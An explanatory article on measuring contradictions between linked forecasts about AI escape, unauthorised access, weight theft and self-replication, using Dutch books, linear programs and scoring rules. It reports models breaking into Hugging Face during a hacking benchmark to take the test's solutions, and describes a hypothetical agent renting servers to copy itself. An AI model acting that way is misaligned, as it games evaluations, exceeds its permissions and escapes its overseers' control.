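# Consistency checks across linked AI forecasts: why probabilities for related questions contradict one another

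## Linked questions and the rules their probabilities must obey

A forecast about AI usually gives a probability for a yes-or-no question with a deadline, such as whether, before 2030, an AI system will break into a computer it has no permission to use. Forecasting websites, expert surveys, betting markets and risk analysts all publish such probabilities, and many of their questions concern related events. A reader might find 30% for an AI system escaping its operator's control before 2030, 80% for an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a computer, and 40% for a leading model spreading to people its developer never meant to have it. (These and the other round numbers below are illustrations, not actual forecasts.) Whether all three can be right depends on exactly how the events are defined and which of them can happen without the others.

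Questions are linked when their answers logically constrain one another: one event may contain another, exclude it, overlap with it, or be the condition in a conditional forecast of it. A set of probabilities for linked questions is coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce all of them together. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) formally defines stated probabilities q₁, …, qₙ for events E₁, …, Eₙ as coherent if some probability measure P has P(Eᵢ) = qᵢ for every i. This requirement is weak, since a forecaster can meet it whether they think an event almost certain or almost impossible.

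### Escape, unauthorised access and proliferation

Escape, as used here, means an AI system running outside the control of its developer or operator. Unauthorised access means an AI system entering a computer system without permission. Proliferation means the spread of an AI model's weights to holders its developer did not intend, by theft, leak or self-replication (the model copying itself to new machines). The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as representing a model's knowledge. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, which counts as proliferation only if a question's wording includes it.

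None of these events implies another. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while it was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test and had taken them from its production database. In this case, an AI system gained unauthorised access while its operator was still running it.

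Proliferation does not require a break-in. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility of a malicious insider who gets a well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government. An employee with the right permissions could instead deliver them on a storage drive. If outsiders stole the weights, there would certainly be a break-in, but humans would carry it out without any action by the AI. Escape can also happen without a break-in. An agent might keep running on a server its operator lawfully rented, after the operator has lost the means to stop it.

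The phrase "unauthorised access" can mean access by a model or access to one. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has separate entries for a model trying to obtain unauthorised access to tools or systems and for unauthorised access to a model. New York's RAISE Act, in the version lawmakers passed in 2025 and have since amended, had a single entry for theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape "of the model weights", in the text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). A forecaster who took that entry to be about AI systems hacking computers would be estimating the probability of a different event.

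### How wording creates nesting

Two events are nested when the narrower one cannot happen without the wider one. Under the plain definitions above, escape and unauthorised access overlap, but neither is nested in the other. Other definitions change that relationship, especially those of "loss of control", the term researchers and legislators most often use for something like escape.

*The Missing Boundary*, a paper from September 2026, has one of the widest definitions of loss of control. It counts an agent as out of control if the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Bad intentions and blocked attempts do not count, but every forbidden break-in with an outside effect does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a much stricter definition, under which the system must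 operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face break-in meets the wide definition but falls far short of the strict one.

So 80% for unauthorised access and 30% for loss of control are consistent if the forecaster is using the strict definition of loss of control. Under the wide definition they contradict each other, assuming the break-ins have outside effects, because unauthorised access would then be a kind of loss of control and could not be more likely than loss of control as a whole.

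Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the published definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The definitions differed, for example, on whether control can be regained once lost. They proposed three degrees: "deviation" for harms that are easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great but containable damage, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. Publications also differ on how control can be lost. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats theft of a model as one way for it to escape its developer's control, so some proliferation counts as escape by definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss of control that humans cause by deliberately releasing a highly agentic system. The evaluation group METR avoids the term in the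 main question of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and asks about "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which is close to escape as defined here.

Journalists use the words more loosely. Fortune described the OpenAI models as escaping control in its headline, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses "escape" for models that got out of a company's internal tests. Google and Meta have also disclosed such cases, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. If leaving a test environment counts as escape, then escape has already happened, and the only correct probability for "an AI system will have escaped by 2030" is 100%.

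### The rules

In the table, A stands for unauthorised access and E for escape, both before 2030 unless the row gives another date.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(E) + P(not E) = 1 | Escape 30%, so no escape 70% |
| Nested events | P(narrower) ≤ P(wider) | An escape that kills someone 5%, so any escape at least 5% |
| Deadlines | P(by earlier date) ≤ P(by later date) | Escape before 2028 20%, so before 2030 at least 20% |
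| Both | max(0, P(A) + P(E) − 1) ≤ P(A and E) ≤ min(P(A), P(E)) | A 80% and E 30%, so both between 10% and 30% |
| Either | max(P(A), P(E)) ≤ P(A or E) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(E)) | A 80% and E 30%, so at least one between 80% and 100% |
| Product rule | P(A and E) = P(A) × P(E given A) | 80% × 35% = 28% |
| Total probability | P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A) | 80% × 35% + 20% × 10% = 30% |

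California's Senate Bill 53 and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contain an example of nested events. Under the California bill, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The federal bill has nearly the same clause without the injury condition. So for the same models over the same period, an incident under the California clause can't be more likely than one under the federal clause. Both bills also list loss of control, again with the injury condition only in California's. But the federal bill's definitions don't include the term, and in one commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, it covers any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. A forecaster who reads the term more strictly will give a lower probability for what looks like the same event.

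The deadline rule is nesting applied to time, since anything that happens before 2028 also happens before 2030. A "when" question contains a series of deadline questions. For example, the combined forecast for *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), on the forecasting website Metaculus, at one point had a lower quartile in April 2027, a median in November 2028 and an upper quartile in January 2031. This means the forecast gave the event a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of happening by those dates. A single forecast like this cannot break the deadline rule, because cumulative probability never falls, but forecasts on separate deadline questions can, because people can answer one question without looking at the other.

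The last two rows involve conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another happens. By the total-probability rule, the overall probability of escape is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. A forecaster who gives 35% for escape if there is unauthorised access and 10% if there is none cannot consistently give 40% for escape overall.

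Hess and Levine use a weather example to sort such conditions into two kinds. Some are equations. The probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy", so any two of these numbers fix the third. Others are inequalities, which arise only because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. These include the bounds on "both" and "either", which allow a wide range of values. If we know only that A has a probability of 80% and E has a probability of 30%, the bounds rule out a forecast of 35% for both but allow 12% or 29%.

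### Atoms

All seven rules follow from one piece of bookkeeping. An atom is one complete combination of yes and no answers that a set of linked questions allows. Two overlapping events have four atoms, and a forecaster with a full view of the matter has a probability for each:

| | Unauthorised access | No unauthorised access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 28% | 2% | 30% |
| No escape | 52% | 18% | 70% |
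| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Every other probability is a sum of cells or a ratio of such sums. The probability of escape is 28 + 2, or 30%, and the probability of at least one of the two events is 28 + 2 + 52, or 82%. The probability of escape given unauthorised access is 28 out of 80, or 35%. A set of forecasts is coherent exactly when a table like this, with no negative cells and a total of 100%, can reproduce every number in the set.

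The table also explains where the bounds on "both" come from. With the totals fixed at 80% for access and 30% for escape, "both" is lowest when the "neither" cell is empty, which leaves 10% for both, 70% for access alone and 20% for escape alone. It is highest, at 30%, when the "escape alone" cell is empty, which means the forecaster believes that every escape involves unauthorised access. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) gives the same result in geometric form and extends it to conditional events. Each atom is a point whose coordinates are the truth values of A, E and "A and E": (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A triple of probabilities is coherent if it is a weighted average of those four points, and the weights, which are the cells of the table, are then unique.

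Nesting one event inside another rules out some atoms. Suppose the second question defines loss of control broadly enough to include every case of unauthorised access. Access without loss of control is then impossible, so the "both" cell must hold the full 80% probability of unauthorised access. But that cell is part of the loss-of-control row, which adds up to only 30%. The forecaster's two numbers now contradict each other because the definition changed.

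Three overlapping events have eight atoms, or combinations of which events happen and which don't, and ten events can have 1,024. People who forecast one question at a time are unlikely to have assigned a probability to each combination.

### Settling, combining and scoring forecasts

The meaning of a published forecast depends on its resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question is settled yes or no. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) is about a report of an independent break-in, so the answer should stay no if nobody reports the break-in or if a human directed it. Manifold's copy of the question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, has a 2033 deadline but closes to trading in 2030, which puzzled at least one user. Anyone checking it against other forecasts has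 to know which date is the deadline.

Most published numbers are also aggregates, usually the median or mean of many people's forecasts. An aggregate can be incoherent even when every contributor is coherent. Suppose three forecasters give probabilities that a particular leading model's weights will first get out through theft, first get out through a leak, or not get out at all before 2030. Each puts 80% on a different answer and 10% on each of the others, so each forecaster's numbers add up to 100%. The median for each answer is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. Using means avoids this problem, provided the same people answer every question.

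The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy once a question has an answer. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions, so lower is better. The Metaculus question about reports before 2025 stood at 5% and resolved no, for a score of 0.05² = 0.0025. Had it resolved yes, the score would have been 0.95² = 0.9025. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The squaring also rewards honesty, because if someone believes an event has probability p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Hess and Levine call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

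Coherent forecasts can be much less accurate than incoherent ones. Suppose that on 1 July 2026 one forecaster gave a 2% probability that an AI system would gain unauthorised access to an outside computer by the end of the year, and 98% that none would. These probabilities are coherent, but after the Hugging Face break-in they score 0.96, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A colleague gave 97% to yes and 10% to no, which add up to seven percentage points too much. A bettor could have exploited her with a Dutch book, a set of bets at her own stated odds that loses her money whatever happens, yet her average score is about 0.005. If a set of probabilities is incoherent, at least one must be wrong, though the incoherence doesn't show which one or by how much, and coherence is no evidence that any of them is right.

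These rules also apply only to probabilities from the same forecaster. If Ana gives 30% to loss of control in the strict sense and 20% to loss of control in the wide sense, she has contradicted herself and should change at least one number. If Ana gives the 30% and Ben gives the 20%, they cannot both be right, but each may have a consistent table of atoms. Experts disagree on this subject too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as varying greatly.

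One person's forecasts from two dates can also break a rule without contradicting each other. A forecaster who gave 60% in June 2026 to an AI break-in before 2030, and 95% in August to one before 2028, has broken the deadline rule, but she learned about the Hugging Face incident between the two forecasts. Forecasts contradict each other only if they share a forecaster, a date and a set of definitions, and published AI forecasts seldom meet all three conditions.

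## How contradictions are measured and what they cost

Suppose a forecaster gives 82% to one event and 70% to a wider event that contains it. Both figures come from posted forecasts about AI. Together they break the nesting rule by 12 percentage points, but we can't judge from that gap alone how serious the contradiction is, or how it compares with one spread over five questions. Researchers usually measure a contradiction by how much money a bettor could make from it. It can also be measured by how much accuracy the forecaster loses, and the two measures are closely related.

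### A sure profit

Each probability can be treated as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell at that price. If he buys the contract on the wider event for 70 cents and sells the one on the narrower event for 82 cents, he is 12 cents ahead before either event is decided. The narrower event can't happen without the wider one, so there are only three possible outcomes.

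| Outcome | He collects on the wider event | He pays on the narrower event | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.12 |
| Only the wider happens | $1.00 | $0 | $1.12 |
| Neither happens | $0 | $0 | $0.12 |

The trader makes at least 12 cents whatever happens, so the two trades are a Dutch book. Each contract's stake is the one dollar it pays out, so the guaranteed profit is 12 cents on two dollars, or 0.06 per dollar staked.

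All of this depends on a yes to the narrower question guaranteeing a yes to the wider one. If only the wider question required a newspaper report, for instance, the narrower question could resolve yes while the wider one resolved no, and the bettor would lose 88 cents.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026, *Dutch Books for Language Models*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in the 1920s. It credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving in 1955 that no Dutch book can be made against coherent odds.

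That half of the theorem has a short proof. Under the distribution that produces a coherent set of probabilities, every bet at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero, so no bet can make a profit in every outcome.

The other half is easiest to see on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the narrower event, and the vertical axis shows that of the wider event. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The forecast (0.82, 0.70) lies just outside the triangle's long side, where the two probabilities are equal. A straight line can always separate a convex shape like this triangle from a point outside it, and the line's coefficients are the stakes of a Dutch book. Here the line comes from the wider event's probability minus the narrower event's, which is 0 or 1 at every corner of the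 triangle but −0.12 at the forecast.

Hess and Levine show that for any set of events, the shape is a polytope, a flat-sided solid whose corners are the atoms. Each face corresponds to an inequality and to a bet whose payout is never negative and is zero in as many outcomes as possible. For example, buying the wider contract and selling the narrower one pays nothing in two outcomes out of three. To avoid a Dutch book, a bookmaker only has to check that none of these bets has a negative price, and none of the checks is redundant. For two overlapping events and the event that both happen, the solid is a tetrahedron whose four faces correspond to the bounds on "both" in the table of rules.

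### The linear program and its dual

For larger sets of questions, Andrews and Sarkar find the best Dutch book with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, with negative stakes for contracts he sells. If atom j turns out to be the true one, his profit is

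Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

The program finds the stakes that maximize the bettor's profit in the worst atom, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. Without that cap, the bettor could double his profit by doubling his bets. The maximum is the arbitrage profit, which is zero for coherent probabilities and positive for all others.

For the pair, the best stakes are +½ on the wider event and −½ on the narrower. If both happen, the profit is ½(1 − 0.70) − ½(1 − 0.82) = 0.06. If neither happens, it is −0.35 + 0.41 = 0.06. If only the wider event happens, it is 0.56. The calculation doesn't require knowing the outcome, so anyone can compute the arbitrage profit today for forecasts that won't resolve until 2030.

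Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same answer. Here the dual is to find the coherent set of probabilities closest to the stated ones, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. For 82% and 70%, the closest coherent pair is 76% and 76%. Both probabilities change by 0.06, the same as the guaranteed profit.

If 76% and 76% were the true probabilities, each stated price would be wrong by 6 cents, so the bettor could expect to earn at most 6 cents per dollar staked. No bet can guarantee more than it earns on average, so the guaranteed profit can be at most 0.06, and the bet above reaches that limit. Andrews and Sarkar prove this equality for any set of events with the minimax theorem, which lets them reverse the order in which the bettor picks his stakes and an opponent picks the worst outcome.

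By duality, an arbitrage profit of 0.06 means that at least one of the forecaster's probabilities is off by 6 percentage points or more, because any true probabilities would have to be coherent. The actual errors may be far larger.

A gap of a given size yields less profit when it involves more questions. In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model gave 40.00% to a stock's return falling in one range, 38.33% to the range next to it, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The two separate probabilities add up to 3.34 points less than the combined one. Since the bettor has to divide his stake among three contracts, he can guarantee a profit of only a third of that gap, about 1.1 points.

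Measuring the sure loss per dollar staked is also a convention. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the loss by a different amount depending on whether they take the viewpoint of the gambler, the bookie or a neutral party. In a simple version for the pair, the 12-cent sure loss is 14% of the most the bettor could lose on his two contracts, taken separately (70 + 18 = 88 cents). It is 11% of the most the forecaster could lose (30 + 82 = 112 cents) and 6% of the two dollars of combined stakes. Incoherence figures are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

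### The logarithmic market maker

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) limits the bettor's winnings by supposing that the forecaster changes her prices as he trades, instead of capping his stakes. She acts as a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader based on a scheme that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2002. A bettor who moves the price of a contract from q to p earns ln p − ln q if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The paper measures the forecaster's incoherence by the largest total profit he can guarantee.

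With the pair, his best strategy is to move both contracts to the same price and choose that price so that he earns equally if both events happen or neither does. The price comes out at about 76.5%, and the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(0.82 × 0.70) + √(0.18 × 0.30)) ≈ 0.020.

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of the same question, which should get the same probability. It also works when one event includes the other and the forecaster gives the narrower event the higher probability. In that case there is an extra outcome, in which only the wider event happens, but the bettor earns about 0.35 from it, so his minimum gain doesn't change.

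A check counts as failed at a score of 0.01 or above. A forecaster who gives one party a 50% chance of winning a US presidential election and the other 60%, for a total of 110%, scores about twice that threshold.

The two measures disagree about where in the range a gap does most damage. All three pairs below have a gap of 12 points.

| Narrower event | Wider event | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic measure |
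|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 44% | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 82% | 70% | 0.06 | 0.020 |
| 13% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.073 |

The logarithmic measure is five times as large for the last pair as for the first because the bettor's profit depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old prices, and near zero a change of a few points makes that ratio large. In the last pair, the bettor moves both prices to about 3.7%, which is nearly four times the wider event's original price. In the first pair, he raises the wider event's price from 44% to 50%, an increase of about a seventh. A change of a few points also has a large effect near 100%, where the ratio that matters is between the new and old chances of the event not happening.

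I think most people would agree that 1% and 13% are further apart than 44% and 56%, at least when the event is a disaster.

Paleka and colleagues chose the measure partly because people plan quite differently for a one-in-a-hundred risk than for a one-in-eight risk. A simple count of percentage points would treat probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its complement as equally bad as 89% and 1%, since both totals miss 100% by ten points.

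For small gaps, Hess and Levine approximate the logarithmic measure as the gap squared divided by 4m(1 − m), where m is the midpoint of the two probabilities. The denominator shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1, so the same gap produces a larger measure there. Because the gap is squared, halving it to 6 points, with probabilities of 79% and 73%, cuts the measure to a quarter, about 0.005, which passes the check, while the arbitrage profit only halves, to 0.03.

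### The cost in accuracy

The forecaster may not care about hypothetical bettors, but she presumably wants to be accurate. Here are the total squared errors for her original forecasts and for the corrected pair.

| Outcome | 82% and 70% | 76% and 76% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.1224 | 0.1152 | 0.0072 |
| Only the wider happens | 0.7624 | 0.6352 | 0.1272 |
| Neither happens | 1.1624 | 1.1552 | 0.0072 |

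The corrected pair wins in every row, so she could have known before any event took place that 76% and 76% would score better. The algebra is short. If both questions have the same answer y (1 for yes, 0 for no), then

(y − 0.82)² + (y − 0.70)² = 2(y − 0.76)² + 2(0.06)²,

and the last term, 0.0072, is the penalty for the contradiction. If only the wider event happens, 82% was too high and 70% too low, so moving each towards 76% reduces both errors.

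For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and no rival to a coherent forecast does at least as well in every outcome. De Finetti proved this for squared error. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule, with the scores added up over the questions. Later work relaxed the conditions. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gives conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace squared error, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the total need not be a simple sum over questions.

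The triangle shows why the theorem holds. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the corner for the outcome that occurred. Moving a point from outside the triangle to the nearest point in it brings it closer to all three corners, so the error falls whichever outcome occurs. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance with the same property.

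The scoring rule has to be proper. Predd and colleagues give absolute error as an example of an improper rule, because it rewards people for exaggerating. Under absolute error, the original pair and the corrected pair each score 0.48 if both events happen and 1.52 if neither does, so the contradiction would not worsen the score in those two cases.

With the logarithmic score, the betting and accuracy measures are the same number. The market maker pays the bettor the log score of his prices minus the log score of her own, so his guaranteed profit of 0.020 is also the guaranteed improvement in her log score if she adopts his prices.

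The theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total error, so the error on a single question can rise. If both events happen, the correction lowers the forecaster's probability for the narrower one from 82% to 76%, and her squared error on that question rises from 0.032 to 0.058. If neither happens, her error on the wider event rises instead.

The best correction also depends on how much each question counts. If errors on the wider question count three times as much, moving both numbers to 73% gives the guaranteed improvement. A forecaster who studied the wider question carefully but guessed at the narrower one would do better to keep the 70% and lower the 82%.

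The guaranteed improvement is also small. If neither event happens, the correction removes 0.0072 from a total error of 1.1624, or 0.6%. Nearly all of that error comes from giving high probabilities to events that didn't happen.

### Objections

One objection to the betting argument is that nobody has to bet. A forecaster who posts 82% and 70% on a website hasn't offered to trade with anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an incoherent person might profit, because reversing every trade in a Dutch book guarantees her a gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". Bets can also interfere with one another. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both.

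Hájek himself answers the Czech book by arguing that people should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, which breaks the symmetry between sure losses and sure gains. The philosopher Brian Skyrms finds a different reply in Ramsey, which is that the Dutch book is a dramatic way of exposing an inconsistency. The forecaster values the wider contract 12 cents lower than the narrower one even though it pays at least as much in every outcome, and that is a mistake whether or not anyone trades on it.

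The encyclopedia accepts a limited version of this reply. If we assume a suitable link between people's beliefs and how they value bets, incoherence is a defect in their valuations, but it doesn't follow that every incoherent person is irrational. The limited version is enough for checking published forecasts. The dual problem and the accuracy theorem don't involve bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that accuracy arguments appeal to the purely epistemic value of beliefs, not to the practical results of acting on them.

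Noise is a more practical worry. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard it. Rounding also creates small contradictions, but the dual limits their size. Rounding to whole percentages moves each probability by at most half a percentage point, so it can't produce an arbitrage profit above 0.005, a twelfth of the pair's 0.06.

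Paleka and colleagues offer a second test for other kinds of noise. It compares the size of a contradiction with the random variation expected from a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurs. With 100 independent simulations for each question, a gap of 12 points between 82% and 70% is about two standard deviations, which could just about be chance. With 1,000 simulations, it is more than six. Averaging repeated answers helps to separate noise from lasting contradictions because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, the arbitrage profit from the averaged answers can never exceed the average profit from the separate answers.

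The linear program can become very large, because it has one constraint for every atom and 30 unrelated events have more than a billion atoms. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) proved that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even if each statement combines at most two basic propositions, a restriction that makes the version without probabilities easy.

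Their proof uses a colouring puzzle. The puzzle is whether three colours are enough to colour a network of points so that no two connected points match. For each point, a forecaster gives a probability of one third to each of "this point is red", "this point is green" and "this point is blue". She also gives 100% to the statements that no point has two colours and that no connected points share one. If these probabilities are coherent, every combination of true and false statements with a positive probability is a valid colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of any valid colouring gives two more, and a one-third chance of each of the three produces exactly the stated probabilities. So the forecaster would have to solve the puzzle to find out whether she had contradicted herself.

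So no real forecaster can be coherent about everything. Strictly speaking, someone who has never heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, and is only 90% sure it is true, is incoherent. But the questions people ask about AI are usually much simpler than a colouring puzzle. Ten deadlines for the same event, for example, have only 11 atoms. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also found a fast method for statements about pairs of events, as long as the links between events form no loops.

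A forecaster can benefit without becoming fully coherent. If she moves only halfway, to 79% and 73%, her forecasts still contradict each other, but her total squared error falls by at least 0.0054 whatever the outcome. That is three quarters of the improvement guaranteed by the full correction. However, the new numbers may contradict any answers she has given to other linked questions.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that measured incoherence depends on the choice of questions. A forecaster who gives 70% to the wider event and never answers the narrower question can't contradict herself. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events to a set can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. If the forecaster also gives 20% to the wider event happening without the narrower one, this and her 82% for the narrower event add up to 102%, against 70% for the whole. The arbitrage profit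 then rises from 0.06 to 0.107, although her first two answers have not changed.

The measures also combine contradictions differently. If she makes the same mistake on two unrelated pairs of questions, the arbitrage profit stays at 0.06, because the largest necessary change is still 6 points, but the logarithmic measure doubles to 0.040. An average over all checks would fall if someone added a hundred easy questions that she answered consistently.

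To be compared fairly, forecasters must answer the same questions, and the questions must be varied enough to catch uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of their checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its complement add up to 100%. The same forecaster fails when a question has three possible answers, exactly one of which must be right, because the three probabilities add up to 150%.

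## Posted forecasts of AI escape, self-replication, theft and unauthorised access

The 82% and 70% in the betting example come from two websites. On Manifold, people trade mostly with play money, and the price of a contract serves as its probability. In early 2025, its traders gave an 82% chance that an AI system would spread itself across the internet like a computer virus before 2030. Metaculus publishes the median of its users' forecasts and doesn't run bets. A July 2025 median implies about a 70% chance that an AI will gain unauthorised access to outside systems before 2030. If an AI can spread like a virus only by breaking into computers, unauthorised access must be at least as likely as spreading, so the two numbers contradict each other. Whether it can spread in other ways depends on the detailed wording of the questions.

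### The questions and their readings

The 70% comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment?* (2025), which opened in May 2025. The longest-running version of the Metaculus question about reports of an independent break-in has a 2033 deadline, as does Manifold's copy.

Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market gives an 82% chance that an AI system will copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. It resolves the same way as the Metaculus question it copies, which had no forecasts by January 2025.

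Metaculus asks forecasters whether anyone will steal or leak the weights of a frontier lab's model before 2030. Forecasters give both their own probability and a guess at the crowd's median. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions, showed 68% for their own probability and 65% for the guess.

Two Manifold markets cover narrower events. One resolves YES only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that the weights of one of its models were stolen in a cyberattack. The other covers an AI gaining unauthorised access to high-risk systems, such as power grid controls.

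Some forecasts in the table come from the lists of related questions that Metaculus shows next to two other questions. One, by dschwarz and will_aldred, is about AI theft of intellectual property, and the other, from 2023, is about serious harm involving AI agents. The lists don't give the number of forecasters.

| Event | Deadline | Site | Forecasters | Forecast | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
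| AI gains unauthorised access outside its designated environment | None | Metaculus | – | Median 6 June 2029 | About June 2025 |
| Same | None | Metaculus | 14 | Median 10 July 2028 | July 2025 |
| Same | None | Metaculus | 16 | Median 20 November 2028 | November 2025 |
| Report of an AI independently gaining unauthorised access | Before 2033 | Metaculus | – | 91% | September 2024 |
| Same | Before 2033 | Metaculus | – | 95% | October 2024 |
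| Same | Before 2033 | Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question | 40 | 88% | April 2025 |
| Same | Before 2033 | Metaculus | – | 95% | About June 2025 |
| AI copies itself onto 50 or more devices | Before 2030 | Manifold | 17 | 82% | January 2025 |
| Same | Before 2030 | Manifold | 18 | 82% | April 2025 |
| Theft or leak of a frontier lab's weights | Before 2030 | Metaculus | 6 | 57% | December 2024 |
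| Same | Before 2030 | Metaculus | 7 | 68% | October 2025 |
| One of four labs discloses theft of weights in a cyberattack | Before 2027 | Manifold | 36 | 41% | May 2026 |
| AI gains access to restricted high-risk systems | By end of 2045 | Manifold | 3 | 61% | December 2025 |
| Same | By end of 2045 | Manifold | 5 | 60% | February 2026 |

### From a date to a probability

The July 2025 date forecast gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 10 July 2028 and a 75% chance by 15 May 2030. The start of 2030 comes 540 days into the 674 days between those dates. If probability accumulates evenly over that stretch, the chance before 2030 is

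50% + 25% × 540/674 ≈ 70%.

By November the median had moved to 20 November 2028 and the upper quartile to January 2031, and the same calculation gives 63%.

A forecaster might assume that the event has the same chance of happening each day until it occurs, rather than that its probability accumulates evenly. That gives 71% for the July forecast and 65% for the November one, so the choice of method makes little difference here. The July forecast conflicts with the 82% under any interpolation. It reaches 75% only in May 2030, so it gives the event at most a 75% chance of happening before 2030, at least seven points below the 82%.

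Comparing the date forecast with the question about 2033 is harder, because 2033 lies beyond the upper quartile. The July forecast leaves 25% for dates after May 2030, including 0.4% for dates after 2049. Spreading the other 24.6% evenly from May 2030 through 2049 gives a 78% probability before 2033. If the daily chance implied for 2028 to 2030 continues instead, the probability is 91%. The forecast includes only three quartiles and an upper bound, which isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to what the forecasters had in mind.

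Around June 2025, Metaculus showed both questions in the same list, with a median of June 2029 for the date question and 95% for a reported break-in before 2033. For both forecasts to hold, 45 percentage points of probability would need to lie in the three and a half years after the median. This implies a chance of about 16% a year until June 2029 and about 47% a year after that. Someone who expects AI hacking skills to improve quickly might well believe this. But the 2033 question also requires that the break-in be reported and that the AI act independently. Both conditions should lower its probability, which makes the two forecasts harder to reconcile.

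Forecasts with very short deadlines can be converted into rates too. The version of the 2033 question about reports before 2025 stood at 5% on Metaculus with 22 days to go. At a constant rate, that is equivalent to a 57% chance over a year. The date forecast of July 2025 gave 25% for the following year and a half. Progress in AI can't explain the difference, since the higher rate came first. Perhaps some forecasters added a few percentage points in case an earlier incident qualified, or didn't distinguish carefully between 1% and 5%.

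### The fine print on self-replication

Manifold's question resolves yes only if the system is based on a large language model or a similar foundation model and spreads without continued human control. At least one copy must be running and must copy itself again. At least ten of the devices must have a different owner from the others, so the event wouldn't count if one company owned 41 out of 50.

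The ownership test does not require the owners to object. Suppose an agent with money in an account rents 40 servers from one cloud company and ten from another, and installs a copy of itself on each. Both companies have agreed to let a customer run software on their machines, so the agent passes the test without breaking into anything. It would fail if it rented all 50 servers from one company. It could also spread to computers that hobbyists volunteer.

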